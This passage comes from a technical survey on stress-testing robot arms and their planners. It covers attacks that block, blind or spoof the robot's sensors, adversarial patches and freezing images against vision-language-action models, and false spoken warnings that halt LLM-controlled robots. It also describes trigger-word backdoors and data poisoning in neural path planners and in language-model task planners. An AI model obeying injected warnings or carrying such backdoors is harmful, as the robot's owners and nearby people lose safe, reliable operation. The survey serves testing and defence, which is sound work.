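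Such preferences don't rule out any path, so they should not make the arm easier to block, but they can't help when every remaining path is awkward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their planner may do worse in highly cluttered or changing surroundings, which an obstacle attack creates.

Damped inverse kinematics works later, when a controller converts a desired hand speed into joint speeds. In place of a plain inverse of the Jacobian, it uses

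$$\dot{q} = J^\top\left(JJ^\top + \lambda^2 I\right)^{-1}\dot{x},$$

where a larger damping factor $\lambda$ gives slower joints and a less accurate hand. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the two-link arm behaves as follows when the controller requests 0.25 metres a second outward.

| Elbow bend | Elbow speed (radians a second) | Share of requested outward speed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 0.7 | 98 percent |
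| 10 degrees | 2.2 | 38 percent |
| 2 degrees | 0.7 | 2 percent |

With damping, the elbow no longer has to turn at 29 radians a second, but the hand hardly moves. If the arm were commanded to back away from a person, it would retreat at about 6 millimetres a second. Damping also makes the hand stray from its intended path, and a chosen set of boxes leaves less room for the hand to stray safely.

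Many controllers limit the drawbacks of damping by increasing it only near a singularity. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee compared fixed and adaptive damping with an undamped method on 500 targets, and all three methods solved every target. But the test included no severe singularities (the condition number never exceeded about 58) and scored only the hand's position, so it does not show how much protection damping gives.

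A control barrier function can enforce a minimum manipulability, or floor, while the arm moves. If $w_{\min}$ is the floor and $h(q) = w(q) - w_{\min}$, the controller must keep

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h.$$

When $\alpha$ is 2 per second and manipulability is 0.05 above its floor, it may fall by at most 0.1 per second. At the floor, it may not fall at all. In each control cycle, the software finds the permitted command closest to the original one.

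Forghani, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Space Singularity Avoidance for Control Affine Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a two-link arm with a limit based on the smallest singular value. The limit reduced spikes in joint speed about 70-fold at one joint and 100-fold at the other. But the target was exactly at the arm's full reach, and the limit kept the arm from straightening enough to get there. Zhang, Li and Figueroa (2024), in *Constrained Passive Interaction Control*, set a minimum manipulability of 0.1 for a simulated Franka Research 3. The controller held manipulability at about 0.11 on a task that would otherwise have taken it below the minimum.

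These guarantees hold only if the controller has a permitted command available. Forghani and colleagues warn that motor limits can make the condition impossible to meet. Zhang and colleagues note that constraints can also conflict, so their controller strictly enforces those on joint limits and self-collision but may relax those on singularities and outside obstacles. An adversary could place boxes to create this conflict, so that the arm must either move closer to a singularity or leave a smaller gap to the boxes.

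### How a floor can make the arm easier to block

A strict floor forbids postures beyond those that obstacles already block. In the two-link arm, a floor of 0.125, half the maximum, restricts the elbow to bends between 30 and 150 degrees. This removes a third of the elbow's range but only about 13 percent of the area the hand could reach. Cui and colleagues found that their dexterity limit, which they stress is an engineering choice, ruled out 40.8 percent of the joint range of a UR5e before they considered any obstacles.

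The floor can also stop the arm from moving between postures that are still allowed. The two-link arm can only switch its elbow to the other side by straightening or folding completely, and both postures are singular. Suppose the arm starts with its elbow to the left, and an adversary blocks every left-elbow path to the part. Without a floor, the arm may be able to straighten, bend the other way and reach the part with its elbow to the right. Any floor above zero prevents this, so the adversary only has to block the left-elbow paths.

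Six-joint arms can have the same problem. Such an arm is singular whenever the determinant of its Jacobian is zero, and the postures that meet this single condition can form walls across configuration space. A seventh joint helps. *GeoFIK* (2025) explains that a Franka arm generally becomes singular only when two special geometric conditions hold at once, so its singular postures are more like threads than walls, and the arm can usually go around them. A high floor also rules out postures near the singular ones, which may be enough to block a narrow passage between boxes.

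None of these papers tests its method against obstacles chosen by an adversary, so the size of the effect is unknown. A cell owner can measure it by running the attack with the floor off and then on, choosing new box positions each time because the floor may change which ones are worst. If the planner's success rate drops sharply with the floor on, the protection has made denial of service easier.

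The owner can limit the damage by deriving the floor from the task. If the hand must be able to move at 0.25 metres a second in any direction and the joints can turn at 2.62 radians a second, the smallest singular value only needs to be about 0.095 metres per radian. A floor copied from another robot may be far too strict. For example, Zhang and colleagues' floor of 0.1 is higher than every average in Tang and colleagues' results, even with random boxes, although the two may calculate the index differently.

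The floor also doesn't have to apply to the whole path. *Post-Grasp Kinematic Repair for Robotic Insertion via Object-in-Gripper Reorientation* checks the smallest singular value along the insertion movement, and considers turning the part in the gripper so that the arm can insert it from a better posture. Elsewhere on the path, an arm following a joint-space plan can safely pass near a singularity, as long as no force controller or dodging routine can take over there.

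## Testing with false, hidden and misleading obstacles

A motion planner that works correctly can still fail if its scene model is wrong. An assessor can test for this on a computer by changing a copy of an accurate scene model, planning a path in the copy, and checking that path for collisions in the original. Adding an object that doesn't exist may delay or block the arm. Deleting or moving a real object may produce a path that hits it. Increasing the distance the planner must keep from every object shows whether harmless ones can stop the arm.

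### Obstacles that don't exist

*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* measures how much one false obstacle can delay a robot. Its attack tries every position along the planned route and keeps the one that makes the new route longest. In simulation, a wheeled robot drove from the centre of a warehouse to 23 goals. A real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, crossed three small layouts. The team ran each case three times with the false obstacle and three times without.

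| Setting | Mean delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 17.8 seconds | 36 percent |
| Real robot, tunnel | 10.1 seconds | 86 percent |
| Real robot, T-shaped wall | 1.6 seconds | 10 percent |
| Real robot, turn | 0.2 seconds | 2 percent |

The delay depended mostly on what other routes were available. In the tunnel, the obstacle blocked the short route and forced the robot onto a much longer one, while at the turn the robot could go around it with almost no delay. According to the abstract, the delays were larger on the real robot than in simulation, but this is true only of the tunnel, and the average over the three layouts was 32 percent. Timing also mattered because the attack software searched for a position while the robot was already moving. In 8.7 percent of simulated cases, the obstacle appeared too late or in a poor place.

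For an arm, the equivalent of a tunnel is a narrow passage in configuration space, and a false box there may block every route. A planner processes false and real boxes the same way, so the simulated results of Tang and colleagues, in which five boxes reduced planning success to zero, also apply to five false boxes. Unlike real boxes, false ones can appear in mid-air without brackets to hold them.

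An adversary can also create a false obstacle with light. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and finds the same point in both. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the distance between the lenses and $d$ the shift between the two images in pixels, the distance to the point is

$$z = \frac{fb}{d}.$$

With $f = 600$ and lenses five centimetres apart, a shift of 30 pixels means the point is one metre away. If the software matches two unrelated bright spots that are 60 pixels apart, it reports an object at half a metre. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, used projected light to cause such mismatches in two commercial stereo cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense. They also made a commercial drone stop or drift away from an obstacle that wasn't there. This attack worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres in daylight. They didn't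 test a robot arm, but Tang and colleagues' real arm also relied on a RealSense camera.

Some false obstacles arise without an adversary. A camera on an arm's wrist can capture the arm itself, so *COMPASS* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) removes the arm's own links from the map. If that step fails, the planner may treat the arm as already in collision and reject the planning request at once.

### Obstacles that the robot misses

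The blindspot attacks by Wu and colleagues place objects where the sensors can't detect them, but objects within the sensors' field of view can also be hidden. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors deflected a vehicle's laser beams away from a traffic cone and towards the ground. The sensor returned plausible measurements of the ground, so a monitor that checks for missing data would probably not detect the attack. A different arrangement of mirrors caused the vehicle's software to report another vehicle that did not exist. Polished metal in a robot cell might cause similar errors by accident, although the study tested only driving software.

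The clearest evidence from a real arm comes from a test with ordinary clutter. *Visibility-Aware Task and Motion Planning with Task-Centric Perception* (Chintalapudi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Franka arm with a wrist camera moving cleaning supplies onto a tray. Cardboard boxes hid parts of the supplies, and the first picture didn't show all the objects already on the tray. When the software updated its model only from what the camera happened to see, the arm succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. It tried grasps that looked clear only because a box hid the rest of the object, and it tried to put things down where they would hit other objects. When the arm deliberately looked at the relevant areas first, it succeeded in all 10 attempts.

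### Interference with an arm's cameras

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested physical interference on a Franka arm with two RealSense cameras and a microphone. Six attacks targeted the cameras with lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound, and two targeted the microphone. Four vision-language-action models (VLAs) were each used to control the arm as it moved a block. They succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts without interference and in 12 of 240 under the camera attacks. π0 achieved 11 of those 12 successes. The arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically.

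Lu and colleagues say their real results agree closely with their simulations, but some differ greatly. In simulation, π0 succeeded in at least 77 percent of attempts under the strongest projected light, but on the real arm it succeeded in 1 of 10. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but an assessor should not take a good simulated result as evidence that the system will work with a real camera.

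As a defence, they retrained the models with attacked images mixed into the data. This raised OpenVLA's success on one set of tasks from 0 to 67 percent under ultrasound blur. Without attacks, success fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points across their results, less than the roughly 3 percent they state. The drop was larger for π0 on long tasks, at almost 8 points. They tested the defence in simulation against the same six kinds of attack used in training, so the results don't show whether it would work against a new kind.

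These policies act directly on camera images, so the study does not measure how a classical planner would fail. If interference leaves such a planner with no depth readings, the outcome depends on whether its map treats the unmeasured area as free or occupied.

### Small errors in the wrong place

A scene model can be accurate on average and still cause a collision. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, demonstrated this with two driving planners in simulation. They first tuned the system until 100 random samples of its detector's typical errors caused no collisions in any of five scenarios. They then searched for errors that did:

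1. Delete one vehicle from the perceived scene for the whole run, and check whether the car crashes.
2. Shorten the time for which the vehicle is missing until it is only just long enough to cause a crash.
3. Restore missed detections at random and add small position errors, keeping each change only if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

In one left turn, the car crashed after a single missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of six centimetres. Most of the harmful errors found scored better on standard measures than 99 percent of the detector's ordinary results.

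These failures were also isolated. Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so random testing is likely to miss such failures, and an adversary would need precise control to cause them. Sadeghi and colleagues could not estimate how often such errors would occur in normal driving.

The important errors in an arm's scene model are those close to the arm's path. Suppose a model has an average error of two millimetres, but one fixture is 15 millimetres closer to the path than the model shows. If the path clears the modelled fixture by 10 millimetres, the arm will hit the real one. Chintalapudi and colleagues' results suggest that concentrating on such errors helps. On a cluttered table, their software succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts when it corrected the object with the largest error first, and in 9 of 10 when it gave priority to objects near the hand's planned path.

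In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested software that modifies a simulated humanoid's commands to prevent collisions. They added random noise to the obstacle distances in some runs and delayed them in others. Of the methods compared, the one that deteriorated most sharply under noise had the fewest collisions under delay, so testing with only one kind of error could lead an owner to choose the wrong method. The results are preliminary and come from one benchmark task. Errors chosen by an adversary could also do more damage than random noise.

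### Harmless objects that stop a robot

An overly cautious planner can block a robot even when the scene model is accurate. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found nine flaws of this general kind in three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. They attribute eight to overly cautious settings or logic and the ninth to a probable programming error.

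In one case, the planner kept 0.4 metres from any object beside the road. Two cardboard boxes just outside a 2.7-metre-wide lane therefore left 1.9 metres of usable width, less than the car's width of 2.11 metres. The car stopped permanently although the lane was empty. Wan and colleagues also recorded sensor data while driving a real car between a box and a bin beside a marked lane. When they ran Autoware on these recordings, it output a stop decision for every frame.

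They wrote rules, called planning invariants, to separate excessive caution from sensible caution. Each rule consists of a situation, limits on where objects may be, and what the vehicle must still do. For example, if every stationary object is outside the lane, the vehicle must keep driving. Their software then moved the objects within those limits and searched for violations.

The control test described earlier, which adds boxes outside the space swept by a working path, applies the same idea to a robot arm, as long as the boxes leave the clearance the cell actually needs. If the planner fails with its normal safety margin but succeeds with a smaller one, the margin caused the failure. *UniManip* (2026), a method for planning from a single camera view, keeps the hand's path more than five centimetres from obstacles, so it can't use a gap narrower than ten centimetres, however slim the hand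 is.

Reducing the margin is a risky fix because the margin may be there to absorb sensor errors. Wan and colleagues suggest varying it with speed, since a slow vehicle needs less room. An adversary can also exploit a robot's obstacle avoidance to steer it instead of stopping it. In *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) learned from observation how a robot avoids obstacles, then used a second robot as a moving obstacle to drive it into a trap.

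### Checking the scene model

Suppose two independent sensors each miss 1 percent of real objects and each report an object in 1 percent of empty places. If the map accepts an obstacle when either sensor reports it, it misses only 0.01 percent of objects but shows false obstacles in about 2 percent of empty places. If both sensors must agree, the map misses about 2 percent of objects but shows false obstacles in only 0.01 percent of empty places. When the sensors disagree, it is therefore better for the robot to pause and look again than to apply either rule automatically.

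The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Two cameras of the same model may make the same error, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack on a vehicle's camera and laser scanner. A sensor that measures something different gives a stronger check. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) defends a mobile robot's position estimate by comparing its laser scanner with its motion sensors, and switches to the motion sensors when something looks wrong. An arm's joint sensors could provide a similar check, because the arm's position in the camera image should match the position calculated from those sensors.

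**Tests should record how long, and from how many viewpoints, the robot has observed an obstacle.** *Volumetric Occupancy Detection* (2023) explains how OctoMap, an open-source mapping package, combines repeated readings. If OctoMap has recorded a small cell of space as empty $k$ times, it needs at least $k$ contrary readings to mark the cell occupied. Without a limit on past evidence, a box placed on a bench that had been empty for ten minutes would take another ten minutes to appear. OctoMap therefore limits how much past evidence counts. With a limit equivalent to ten readings, and a sensor taking 30 readings a second, the box would appear in about a third of a second.

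More readings don't help if they all repeat the same mistake. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, combining false readings over several frames raised the vehicle software's confidence in the phantom object. A reading from another position is more informative. In the navigation method *ERA* (2026), a wrong distance estimate put an obstacle across a passage, and later views that showed free space removed it. *ERA* also uses the robot's own movement as evidence. Likewise, if an obstacle appears in a space that an arm has just swept through without contact, the system should take another reading before planning around it. This check also delays the response to real objects, so the safety controller must not depend on it.

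ROS 2's security features can reject map messages from unknown programs, but *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that they protect data only after a program publishes it, so malicious software can change the data earlier and still get it accepted as genuine. The proposed remedy is for secure hardware at the sensor to sign each reading together with a counter that only goes up, which prevents forgery and replay. The mapping software also needs protection, because it produces the scene model after the sensor has signed its readings. Signatures cannot detect a false obstacle made of light, because the sensor did measure it.

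### The price of treating unseen space as occupied

The remaining check forbids the arm from moving through space that no sensor has observed. *UFOMap* (2020), a mapping package based on OctoMap, supports this by labelling space as unknown until there is strong evidence that it is free or occupied. The drone planner in *FASTER* (2019) addresses the choice between planning only through known free space, which can make flight slow, and planning through unknown space, which is faster but has no safety guarantee. *FLAP* (2026) adds that avoiding unknown space can trap a robot in dead ends.

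For a robot under attack, the rule replaces the risk of a collision with the risk that the arm is blocked. An adversary can block the arm by obstructing only the camera's view. A card five centimetres square, held half a metre in front of a camera, hides about 11 litres of space over the next metre, almost 90 times the volume of one of Tang and colleagues' boxes. At half that distance, the card hides four times as much of the same region. *UniManip* uses a related rule that forbids all the space below any occupied cell, so a false box in mid-air also blocks the column beneath it.

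Moving the camera can recover much of the lost space. Chintalapudi and colleagues' software labels each cell empty, full or unknown. It identifies the space the arm will need to pick up and place an object, then chooses camera positions that cover it. The wrist camera views both areas before the pick because an object in the gripper would block its view. If the software still can't confirm the required space, it makes a new plan.

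This method has gaps that an adversary might use. It accepts a movement once the camera has confirmed a set fraction of the required points, so a small obstacle could remain among the unconfirmed points. Someone could also add an object near the tray after the camera has viewed that area. The method needs at least one clear viewpoint and doesn't move objects to create one, so blocking every useful view would stop the task. Chintalapudi and colleagues tested the method in clutter but not against an adversary.

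Where cameras have no view, the arm can find obstacles by touch. In *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025), the arm detects a contact, pulls back, updates its map and plans again. This is reasonable only where a light touch is harmless, which rules out hot parts and fragile fixtures. Another compromise is to estimate what the hidden space contains. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to predict collisions in partly hidden scenes, and the arm can respond in under 10 milliseconds. The prediction could be wrong if somebody deliberately hides an unusual object.

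An assessor can compare the effects of treating hidden space as free or occupied in a particular robot cell by hiding the same regions and testing under each assumption. For each setting, they record the planning success rate and the share of paths that collide in the accurate model. If treating hidden space as occupied blocks many tasks, adding another camera or a planned look at the hidden regions is safer than letting the arm move through space it hasn't seen.

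## Testing robots run by learned policies and language models

Learned models can take over different parts of a robot's planning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces the motion planner and outputs movements directly. A neural path planner uses a neural network to guide a classical search. A language model can work above the planner, turning a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions for other software to carry out. The tests have to change because a learned model may never check for collisions or report that it is stuck.

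### Moving without a collision check

*Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (2026) describes a VLA that, unlike a sampling-based planner, never tests postures for collisions. While the robot is running, the policy receives only colour images and the instruction, and does not calculate distances to obstacles. It can avoid obstacles only in ways it has learned from examples.

The paper's remedy is to add obstacle information during training. The training software works out where points on the arm would be if the robot made the predicted movements, and measures the distance $d_i$ from each point to the nearest obstacle. It then adds a penalty of the form

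$$\lambda \sum_i \max(0,\ \delta - d_i)^2$$

to the training error, where $\delta$ is the distance at which the penalty starts and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\delta$ is five centimetres, a point six centimetres from an obstacle adds nothing, a point one centimetre away adds 16 units, and a point one centimetre inside the obstacle adds 36. The finished policy still makes no distance check, so the penalty can discourage collisions but cannot rule them out.

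Many VLAs also output commands in groups called action chunks. *ActFovea* (2026) points out that the robot then carries out several commands between camera updates. If a chunk holds ten commands and the robot executes 20 a second, an obstacle that appears just after an update does not affect the robot's commands for half a second. A hand moving at 0.25 metres a second travels 12.5 centimetres in that time. Tests should therefore include obstacles that appear partway through a chunk.

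*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) found that a policy's confidence scores did not reliably reveal the risk of a collision in learned agents that follow instructions to move through buildings. Recent movements were enough to predict repeated contact, because a stuck agent keeps pressing against the same object, but predicting the first contact required geometric information. The agents' other options were also little help, because a safe alternative scored close to the chosen action in only 0.4 to 4.0 percent of risky decisions. The figures may differ for robot arms.

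A run can count as a success even if the arm hit something on the way. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) therefore scores π0.5 on three measures: how often it completes the task, how often it touches an obstacle, and how often it completes the task without touching one. Some of the test obstacles move adversarially during the run.

### The same boxes in front of two VLAs

Tang and colleagues tested whether boxes placed using only the arm's geometry would also stop OpenVLA and π0.5. The table gives the success rate in percent.

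| Model and box positions | One box | Three boxes | Five boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, random | 45.6 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| OpenVLA, planner-in-the-loop attack | 36.4 | 18.8 | 0 |
| OpenVLA, heatmap attack | 34.0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, random | 58.6 | 58.4 | 52.2 |
| π0.5, planner-in-the-loop attack | 51.2 | 42.6 | 0 |
| π0.5, heatmap attack | 47.4 | 14.2 | 0 |

Both models did poorly even with boxes at random positions. With one random box, the classical planners succeeded in 75 to 98 percent of attempts, while OpenVLA succeeded in less than half. Going from one random box to five hardly changed OpenVLA's success rate, which suggests that it often failed at the task itself, but there is no result without boxes to confirm this. The attack's effect is therefore best measured by comparing success rates under attack with those under random placement. They were 11 to 12 percentage points lower with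 one box and about 44 points lower for both models with three.

Tang and colleagues conclude that learned policies and classical planners share the same geometric bottlenecks, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With three chosen boxes, the classical planners still found a path in 22 to 65 percent of attempts, so a path existed in each of the three scenes. The paper does not specify whether the VLAs faced the same scenes, but if they did, OpenVLA failed every time at a task that was possible. There was a similar gap under the planner-in-the-loop attack, whose five boxes reduced both VLAs' success rates to zero but left the classical planners' at 40 to 75 percent.

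The boxes' appearance could cause some of the failures. A classical planner uses only a box's shape and position, while a VLA receives an image containing an object that may not resemble anything in its training data. The control test with boxes outside the space the arm needs can separate the effect of appearance from that of obstruction, as long as the camera can see the boxes. If success falls just as far in that test, the policy is reacting to the changed image, since the boxes don't block the arm.

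Even the successful runs came close to collisions. With one random box, the average joint-space clearance was about 0.010 for OpenVLA and 0.013 for π0.5, compared with 0.023 to 0.045 for the classical planners. If these distances are in radians, OpenVLA typically came within about half a degree of joint movement of a collision. Choosing the box deliberately instead of at random reduced the clearance by 17 to 20 percent.

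At a success rate of zero, the classical planners reported failure, while the VLAs kept sending commands and the arm drifted into contact with the obstacle. An assessor should first run the test in simulation, or with low limits on speed and force, and record the time and force of the first contact as well as whether the task succeeded.

### Tests of newer models

Researchers have tested the most recent VLAs broadly, but mostly against ordinary disturbances. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 simulated tabletop tasks. It applied 22 disturbances, such as blurred images, delayed commands and errors in the measured hand position, each at three strengths. It ran each model 200 times without disturbances and 13,200 times with them.

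| Model | Normal success (percent) | Success with disturbances (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 |

These averages don't show some near-total failures. When the instruction included irrelevant content, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA kept less than 2 percent of their normal success rate even at the mildest setting, while the other five models kept 60 to 73 percent. Strong motion blur reduced the success rate of π0.5, the best model overall, to almost zero. Owners therefore need test results for the model in their cell under each kind of disturbance.

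Irrelevant objects in the scene reduced success the least, with models keeping 78 percent of their normal success on average. Hiding part of the camera image reduced it the most, to 33 percent of normal. The result for irrelevant objects makes it less likely that the mere sight of unfamiliar boxes explains Tang and colleagues' zeros, although their boxes and scenes were different.

Chen and colleagues chose the disturbances in advance rather than searching for the most damaging ones, so an adversary could probably find more damaging ones. Attack research still tends to use older models. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, November 2026) tested OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, against adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in the camera's view. Wang, Li and Xu designed the patches on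 one set of tasks, but all seven patch attacks reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 10 percent or less on that set and three others.

These patches distort the model's perception of the robot itself, sometimes as if a second robot were in the picture. The proposed defence compares two estimates of where the arm is:

1. Use the joint sensors, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to calculate where the arm should appear in the image.
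2. Find the parts of the image that the model's vision system represents as robot.
3. If the two disagree by more than a set amount, mask the image regions responsible until the disagreement disappears or the masking reaches a limit.

Wang, Li and Xu also tried two attacks designed to evade this check, and both did less damage than the original patches. The defence depends on trustworthy joint sensors and an accurately calibrated camera. It doesn't protect against a real box in the arm's way, because the box doesn't change where the arm appears to be.

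A mathematical guarantee would be stronger than detection, but it is hard to extend to a whole task. *CertVLA* (2026) explains that certifying a single prediction does not cover the states the robot reaches later. A small permitted error in one movement changes the next camera image, which the original certificate does not cover.

### Images that make a policy stop acting

Some VLAs can produce an output that ends a movement or tells the robot to do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to camera images so that the model would keep producing this output whatever the user asked for.

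The attacker doesn't know the instruction in advance, so the altered image has to work with many. The attack software alternates between rewording sample instructions to find versions that resist freezing and adjusting the image to overcome them. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max_{p \in P}\ \mathcal{L}(x', p),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and $P$ the set of reworded instructions. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to freeze.

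With image changes of at most 1.6 percent of the full brightness range, the attack froze OpenVLA in 95.4 percent of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3 percent and π0 in 59.8 percent, an average of 76.2 percent. Random changes of the same size froze OpenVLA in 8.3 percent of cases and never froze the other two. Most of the attack's success came from optimising each image against 20 varied instructions at once, while searching for resistant wordings added only about 2 to 11 percentage points.

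The attack requires the model's weights and direct control of the digital image, so it fits an intruder with access to the camera feed better than a visitor with a printed pattern. The study used simulation data and did not test any defences. The attack also only works if the model has a stop output. Wang, Li and Xu describe π0 as producing continuous movements, so the 59.8 percent figure may not apply to every version of π0.

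A frozen arm is easy to overlook because it looks like one that has finished its job or is waiting for the next. The attack may also last longer than one that misdirects the arm. Movement changes the view of a camera mounted on the arm, which may stop the altered image from working, but a frozen arm keeps the same view. Measuring computing time may not reveal the problem, since Gu and colleagues note that freezing a model does not necessarily increase its computation. A monitor has to check whether the task is progressing, for example whether the part has left the tray.

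### False warnings to a robot that listens

Some robots use a general language model to choose each action, and the model receives a transcript of whatever the microphone picks up. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested whether false safety warnings of up to five words would stop such a robot. The attacker needs no access to the model and no technical skill, because the warnings are ordinary phrases.

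The experiment simulated a home robot. At each decision, one of four models received a picture of the room, the task, the conversation so far and an audio transcript, then chose from 25 possible actions. Steinberg and Gal added false warnings to the transcript. The table shows how often (in percent) the robot stopped completely when Steinberg and Gal used the most effective phrases.

| Model | One warning | Same warning three times | Three different warnings |
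|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2 | 80.0 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6 | 59.4 | 95.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.3 | 29.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0 | 43.3 | 90.0 |

The highest figure, 98.3 percent, is for one model and three of the strongest phrases. Across all 15 phrases, undefended models stopped in about 10 to 40 percent of trials. Using different warnings was more effective than repeating the same one. The models' written reasoning suggests this is because they often treated different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, although every warning came from the same attacker.

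Steinberg and Gal compared seven sets of standing instructions for the models. With the five strongest phrases, models told to trust the audio stopped in 67.6 percent of trials on average. Telling them to obey only registered voices still left 57.8 percent, since a model can't recognise a voice from a transcript. Telling them to distrust all audio reduced stops to 11.7 percent, and requiring at least three signals within five seconds reduced them to 9.1 percent. An adversary could try to meet the three-signal requirement by playing three warnings.

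A robot can fail to do its task without stopping. When told to distrust audio, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10 percent of trials, but in another 88 percent it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing with the task. Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of the total disruption to the false warnings. This implies that Qwen3-VL was disrupted in about two-thirds of trials without false warnings, though elsewhere they put its highest rate without an attack at 59.8 percent.

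The same instruction to distrust audio also reduced the response to genuine hazards to below 7 percent in all four models. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable if the model has only the transcript, because it must treat a real warning and a false one alike when their words are identical.

False reports stopped the robot less often when the camera could check them. A false report of a spill, which the camera could check, stopped it in 2.4 percent of trials, while a false report of a fault inside a motor did so in 10.9 percent. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker before the text reaches the model, and not relying on the language model alone for safety decisions, but they tested neither measure. They also used no physical robot or actual sound, so the results show how the models choose actions but not how well the attack would work in a noisy factory.

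Removing safety training did not reduce how often the robot stopped. A version of Qwen3-VL without it stopped in 14.5 percent of trials, compared with 13.8 percent for the normal version. An owner testing a robot that listens should play genuine and false warnings under the same settings and report both response rates. A useful defence lowers the response rate to false warnings but not to genuine ones.

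### Path planners with hidden behaviour

Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) showed in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* that backdoors can also affect planners that use a neural network to guide RRT or A*. When the trigger, a small object, was on the map, the planner led the robot to the wrong place, kept it inside a chosen area, or sent it back and forth to waste energy.

An attacker who controls the training can combine the two behaviours in one objective,

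$$L = L_{\text{normal}} - \lambda\,\varphi,$$

where $L_{\text{normal}}$ measures errors on ordinary maps and $\varphi$ is positive when the path on a map with the trigger does what the attacker wants. Someone who can only contribute data can get a similar result by poisoning 5 percent of the training set.

On maps the planners had not seen in training, the trigger worked 94 to 99 percent of the time on average. Without the trigger, paths were at most about 3 percent longer than those of a clean planner. A collision check would probably miss the backdoor, because the attack trains the planner to avoid obstacles even on the harmful path. The owner could compare each path with one from a classical planner, which should expose a large detour or a wrong destination.

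Repairing the network is harder. The trigger still worked 85 to 92 percent of the time after the network was retrained on clean data. Xiong and Jagannathan could reconstruct the trigger by searching for a map change that caused the harmful behaviour, but only if they knew which behaviour to look for. Their planners worked on two- and three-dimensional maps, and they left planning in an arm's configuration space to future work.

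### Trigger words in instructions

A word can serve as the trigger in models that take language instructions. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested this on a real, low-cost arm whose task was to pick up a toy brick and place it on a target. They trained a small vision-language-action model (VLA) on 320 normal demonstrations and three poisoned ones, which paired instructions containing a trigger word with commands for a single fixed posture. When the instruction contained the trigger word, the arm moved to that posture and failed all 90 attempts. Otherwise, it succeeded about half the time, as it had before the poisoning.

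A single poisoned demonstration reduced success with the trigger word to 6.7 percent. The poisoning caused only part of that drop, because the unusual word alone lowered the clean model's success from about 50 to 27.8 percent. The result covers one arm, one task and one word. An audit would easily find the poisoned demonstrations, because the image and the command never change during them. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes a subtler aim, which is to use hidden text to make a VLA fail in a way the attacker has chosen.

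*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) plants backdoors in language-model task planners that are activated by trigger words. In the systems studied, many robots share a language model on a central server, and each robot adapts it with a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers sent with every request. The attack poisons only the soft prompt, so inspecting the shared model would not reveal it.

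Across seven language models, the trigger words produced the complete harmful plan in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Without a trigger, the planners behaved safely at least 99.4 percent of the time. A backdoor can respond to many different words, which makes it harder to find. When the attack's optimisation method selected 20 triggers, the least effective one worked 98.1 percent of the time, and other words set off the harmful behaviour in 1.6 percent of cases. The attacker needs access both to poison the training and later to insert a trigger into an instruction.

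Al Nahian and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy partly because the average success rate on six ordinary household tasks hardly changed, but the rates for individual tasks changed much more. For Llama-2-7B, the success rate fell from 96.9 to 61.5 percent on one task and rose from 4.7 to 50.8 percent on another. An owner who kept a trusted earlier version and compared results task by task might notice that something had changed, but wouldn't learn what it was.

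They also had a real arm carry out a harmful plan with toy objects. A motion planner does not protect against this because it checks whether the arm can reach each object without a collision and has no information about the purpose of the movement.

### Using a language model to check the plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence built by several members of the same team, uses a second language model to judge whether a plan is harmful before the robot acts on it. Harm can come from steps that look innocent on their own, such as putting medicine in a box and later throwing the box away. PROTEA therefore removes irrelevant objects from the description of the scene, judges actions one at a time, and records where everything is after each one.

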